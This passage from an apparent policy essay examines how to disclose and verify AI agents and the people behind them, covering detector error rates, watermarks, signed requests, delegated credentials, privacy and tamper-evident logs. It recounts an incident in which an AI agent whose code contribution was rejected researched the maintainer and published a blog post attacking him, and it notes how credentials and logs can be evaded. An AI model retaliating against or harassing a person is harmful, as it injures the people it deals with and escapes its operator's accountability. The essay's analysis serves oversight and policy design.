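| 1% | 2% | 288 | 69% |
| 50% | 2% | 4,600 | 2% |

Detection is least trustworthy when agents are rare, which is also when an undisclosed agent is most likely to surprise the recipient.

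A long correspondence gives a buyer more evidence, but the detector's errors are not independent, because someone whose style it mistakes for AI will be flagged repeatedly. If the errors were independent, a person who wrote twenty emails would have about a one in three chance of at least one false flag, but only about one chance in 26,000 of five or more, so a buyer could ignore a single flag and become suspicious at five. Mirończuk cites concerns that detectors wrongly flag people who write in a second language, and that the fear of being flagged may lead researchers to flatten their prose.

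Detectors are much better suited to measuring AI use across a large group. If their error rates are known, simple arithmetic corrects for them:

AI's share of messages = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the first example, the detector flags 6.4% of the messages, and (6.4% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) gives 5%. The company knows how many messages AI wrote, even though nearly a third of its individual accusations would be wrong. He and Bu's main method likewise produces estimates for groups of papers, not for individual papers. A regulator could use such estimates to check whether many of a platform's unlabelled messages are AI-written, and then demand the platform's records without accusing any of its users.

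A deliberate mark is stronger evidence of AI use than writing style, because a human writer is very unlikely to produce a well-designed mark by accident. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video and to make such output detectable. The European Commission says this doesn't apply where the AI only assists with standard editing. A missing mark proves little, because Keller could have reworded the text or used a system that doesn't add marks. And although a mark shows that an AI produced the words, it doesn't identify who told it to.

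### An agent without a known operator

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free, widely used charting tool. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, citing a requirement that contributions come from people. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him.

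Software was obviously involved. Willison (2026) called the contribution "clearly AI generated" and noticed that the account's profile was full of crab and lobster emoji, a habit among users of the agent software OpenClaw. But Shambaugh lacked principal disclosure. He couldn't find out who was running the agent, ask that person to take the post down, or hold anyone responsible for it.

He tried to work it out from public traces, as he describes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Timestamps on GitHub, where programmers share and review code, showed the agent active day and night for 59 hours, with the attack about eight hours in. No person works like that, so the pattern was good evidence that an AI was acting, but it could not show whether someone had ordered the attack before or during those hours.

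The operator came forward anonymously about a week after the attack. They described the agent as a social experiment and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. When the agent reported a comment, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". They had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine under its own accounts and switched between AI models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

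Shambaugh could check very little of this. In The Shamblog, he estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had only pretended to be an AI. Part of his evidence was that the operator's statement used curly apostrophes while the agent's posts used straight ones, which suggested that they had different authors. His only activity logs covered what the agent did on GitHub. A log of the operator's messages during those 59 hours, if genuine and complete, could have replaced most of this guesswork.

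While the operator was still unknown, Shambaugh had suggested a way for them to prove that they controlled the agent. They would privately send him a secret code, then publish the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This would have shown that the sender controlled the account without revealing a name. The test helps rule out impostors, but it doesn't identify anyone an injured person could sue.

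### Identifiers, signatures and credentials

An agent can also carry evidence of its origin. The weakest form is the user-agent string, which is easy to fake. A developer can make it more reliable by publishing the internet addresses its agents use, so that websites can check a request's address against the list.

A signed web request is harder to fake and doesn't depend on the address. It works like this:

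1. The developer creates two linked digital keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other.
2. Before the agent sends a request, it uses the private key to compute a signature from parts of that request, such as the page's address and the time.
3. The website looks up the published key and checks the signature against the request.
4. If someone has changed the signed parts, or signed them with a different key, the check fails.

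A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with the developer's private key. It doesn't identify the user, because the developer may use the same key to sign requests for millions of people.

Few developers offered even this much at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 agents in their index published stable user-agent strings and address ranges that websites could check. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Twenty-one of the 30 had no documented default of disclosing that an AI was acting. These figures predate the European disclosure duty, so they may be out of date.

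To prove whom an agent acts for, someone has to vouch for the principal. A delegated credential is a signed statement that a particular person or organisation has given a particular agent authority to act. If the packaging company wanted one for Keller's agent, the process could run as follows:

1. The company proves its identity to an issuer that the bakeries trust, such as a bank or a certification body.
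2. The issuer signs a statement with the company's name, the agent's public key, the tasks the agent may perform and an expiry date.
3. The agent attaches this statement to its first email and signs the email with its own private key.
4. The bakeries' software checks both signatures and the date, and asks the issuer whether the company has withdrawn the authority.

The bakeries would then know that the issuer had accepted the company's identity and that the company had authorised whoever holds the agent's key. But a person could also use the key, so the bakeries could not tell from this alone that an AI wrote the email. To disclose AI use as well, the statement has to identify the key's holder as software.

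| Evidence | What it shows about the AI | What it shows about the principal | How someone could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | The sender chose to name an AI agent | Nothing | Type another name |
| Published addresses | The request came from the developer's systems | Nothing | Run the agent elsewhere |
| Signed request | Someone with the developer's key sent it | Usually nothing | Leave out the signature, or steal the key |
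| Delegated credential | Which agent received authority, if the issuer states that it is software | Who authorised it, and for what | Register a front company, or lend the key to someone else |
| Activity log | What the agent did and when | Who gave the instructions, if the log includes them | Edit the log, delete it or act outside it |

Business email is almost the opposite of the web. Many companies' mail servers already sign outgoing messages, so the bakeries' server can probably confirm that Keller's emails came from the packaging company's domain. The signature is good evidence of who the principal is but no evidence of whether an AI wrote the emails, because the server signs everything sent from Keller's mailbox.

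None of these tools exposes an agent whose user wants to hide it. Keller's agent can omit the credential and look like Keller. Signatures and credentials mainly help declared agents, such as those that many websites refuse only because they can't verify them. They could help find concealed agents indirectly if credentials became so common that recipients asked why a business message lacked one. The recipient would still depend on the answer, as a broadcaster does after meeting its duty to inquire.

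### Forgery and privacy

Signatures move the risk of forgery to the keys and to the people who issue credentials. A thief who copies an agent's private key can sign as that agent until the developer cancels the key. A careless issuer can certify a company that exists only on paper, so that its signatures are valid but its name is useless. The bakeries would learn that "Northern Procurement Ltd" had sent the request, but not that a competitor owned it.

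Some people also have reasons to pass as an AI. Shambaugh mentions a study from Tsinghua University that attributed 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, to humans posing as bots. Someone who wants to insult a person or make a reckless promise might pose as an AI so they can blame the software afterwards. A label that reads "written by an AI agent" may therefore need checking too, particularly if the law treats people who use it more leniently.

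The risk to privacy depends on whom the identifier singles out. A signature that all of a developer's users share reveals little about any one of them. A permanent personal credential is much worse, because the landlords, shops and clinics that received it could compare records and piece together that person's life. The woman hiding from a violent former partner would be in danger if her agent had to present the same credential everywhere.

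Giving each recipient a different, short-lived credential would prevent much of this tracking. The credential could show only that someone had authorised the agent, while the issuer kept the name in case a court asked for it, as Pattison and colleagues propose for anonymous browsing. This would protect the woman from landlords but not from a leak at the issuer. It would also be a poor substitute for principal disclosure when companies ask for prices, because the seller needs the name before it answers. A reasonable rule would therefore let private individuals withhold their names in more situations than businesses could.

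### Logs that a court could use

Medical ghostwriting came to light mostly through documents that courts ordered companies to release, often about a decade after the writing. Those documents existed because the company, the agency and the professor had to write to one another about drafts, deadlines and payments. Keller can use an agent without involving anyone else, so her instructions to it may be the only comparable record. If nobody keeps them, a court order will produce only the twenty messages signed "Ruth", which don't show who wrote them.

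For a court to learn as much about her negotiation as it did about Wyeth's articles, someone would have to keep:

- Keller's instructions, including any she added during the negotiation;
- every message the agent sent or received, with the time;
- the name and version of each AI model it used;
- a note of which messages a person opened, changed or approved before sending;
- the account that ran the agent, and who paid for it.

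For the Lisbon hotel, the log would also need to include the commission and any setting that made the agent give it weight when choosing.

Few of today's products reliably keep all of this. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents gave detailed traces of their actions, while 6 showed only summarised reasoning. For many business agents, they couldn't tell from public documents whether anyone could monitor individual runs. Some records survive by accident. Cisco Talos, a security research group, has collected many logs of prompts that AI coding tools left on malicious users' computers. A disclosure rule can't depend on finding such logs, since a careful user will delete them.

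European law does require logs in some cases. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, which triggers duties on record-keeping and human oversight as well as transparency. The technical standards for logging were still in draft when they wrote in April. A sales agent ordinarily falls outside the high-risk group, so the packaging company could comply with the AI Act without keeping any record of Keller's instructions to her agent.

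How long a log is kept matters as much as what it contains. A log that the provider deletes after 90 days is useless if the bakeries first suspect something when the contract comes up for renewal. The obvious minimum is the period in which either side can sue over the contract. The draft AI AGENT Act would work against this by letting users have their agents' records deleted.

Whoever holds the log may also have a reason to alter it. One safeguard is to give each entry a short digital fingerprint computed from its own text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If Keller later changes an instruction, the fingerprints from that entry on will no longer match. She could recompute them all, so the company would also have to send the latest fingerprint to an outside body each day. That body could later confirm that the log was unchanged without having read it. The fingerprints would not reveal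 an instruction missing from the log, such as one Keller gave to a different AI system before copying its output into an email herself.

Full logs are intrusive because they would contain the buyer's messages and prices as well as Keller's. The packaging company could encrypt the logs and release them only to a court or regulator investigating a specific complaint. A family that uses an agent to sell a car shouldn't have to maintain such an archive, so the law would have to require either a smaller record, kept by the agent's provider, or no record at all.

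The matplotlib case is harder because the operator spread the work over several companies' models. Each company might have kept part of the log, but an investigator would have to find out which companies to ask and then match their records. An operator who uses a downloadable model at home leaves no log with any AI company. The investigator then has to start from the accounts the agent used in public, which is why Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete MJ Rathbun's.
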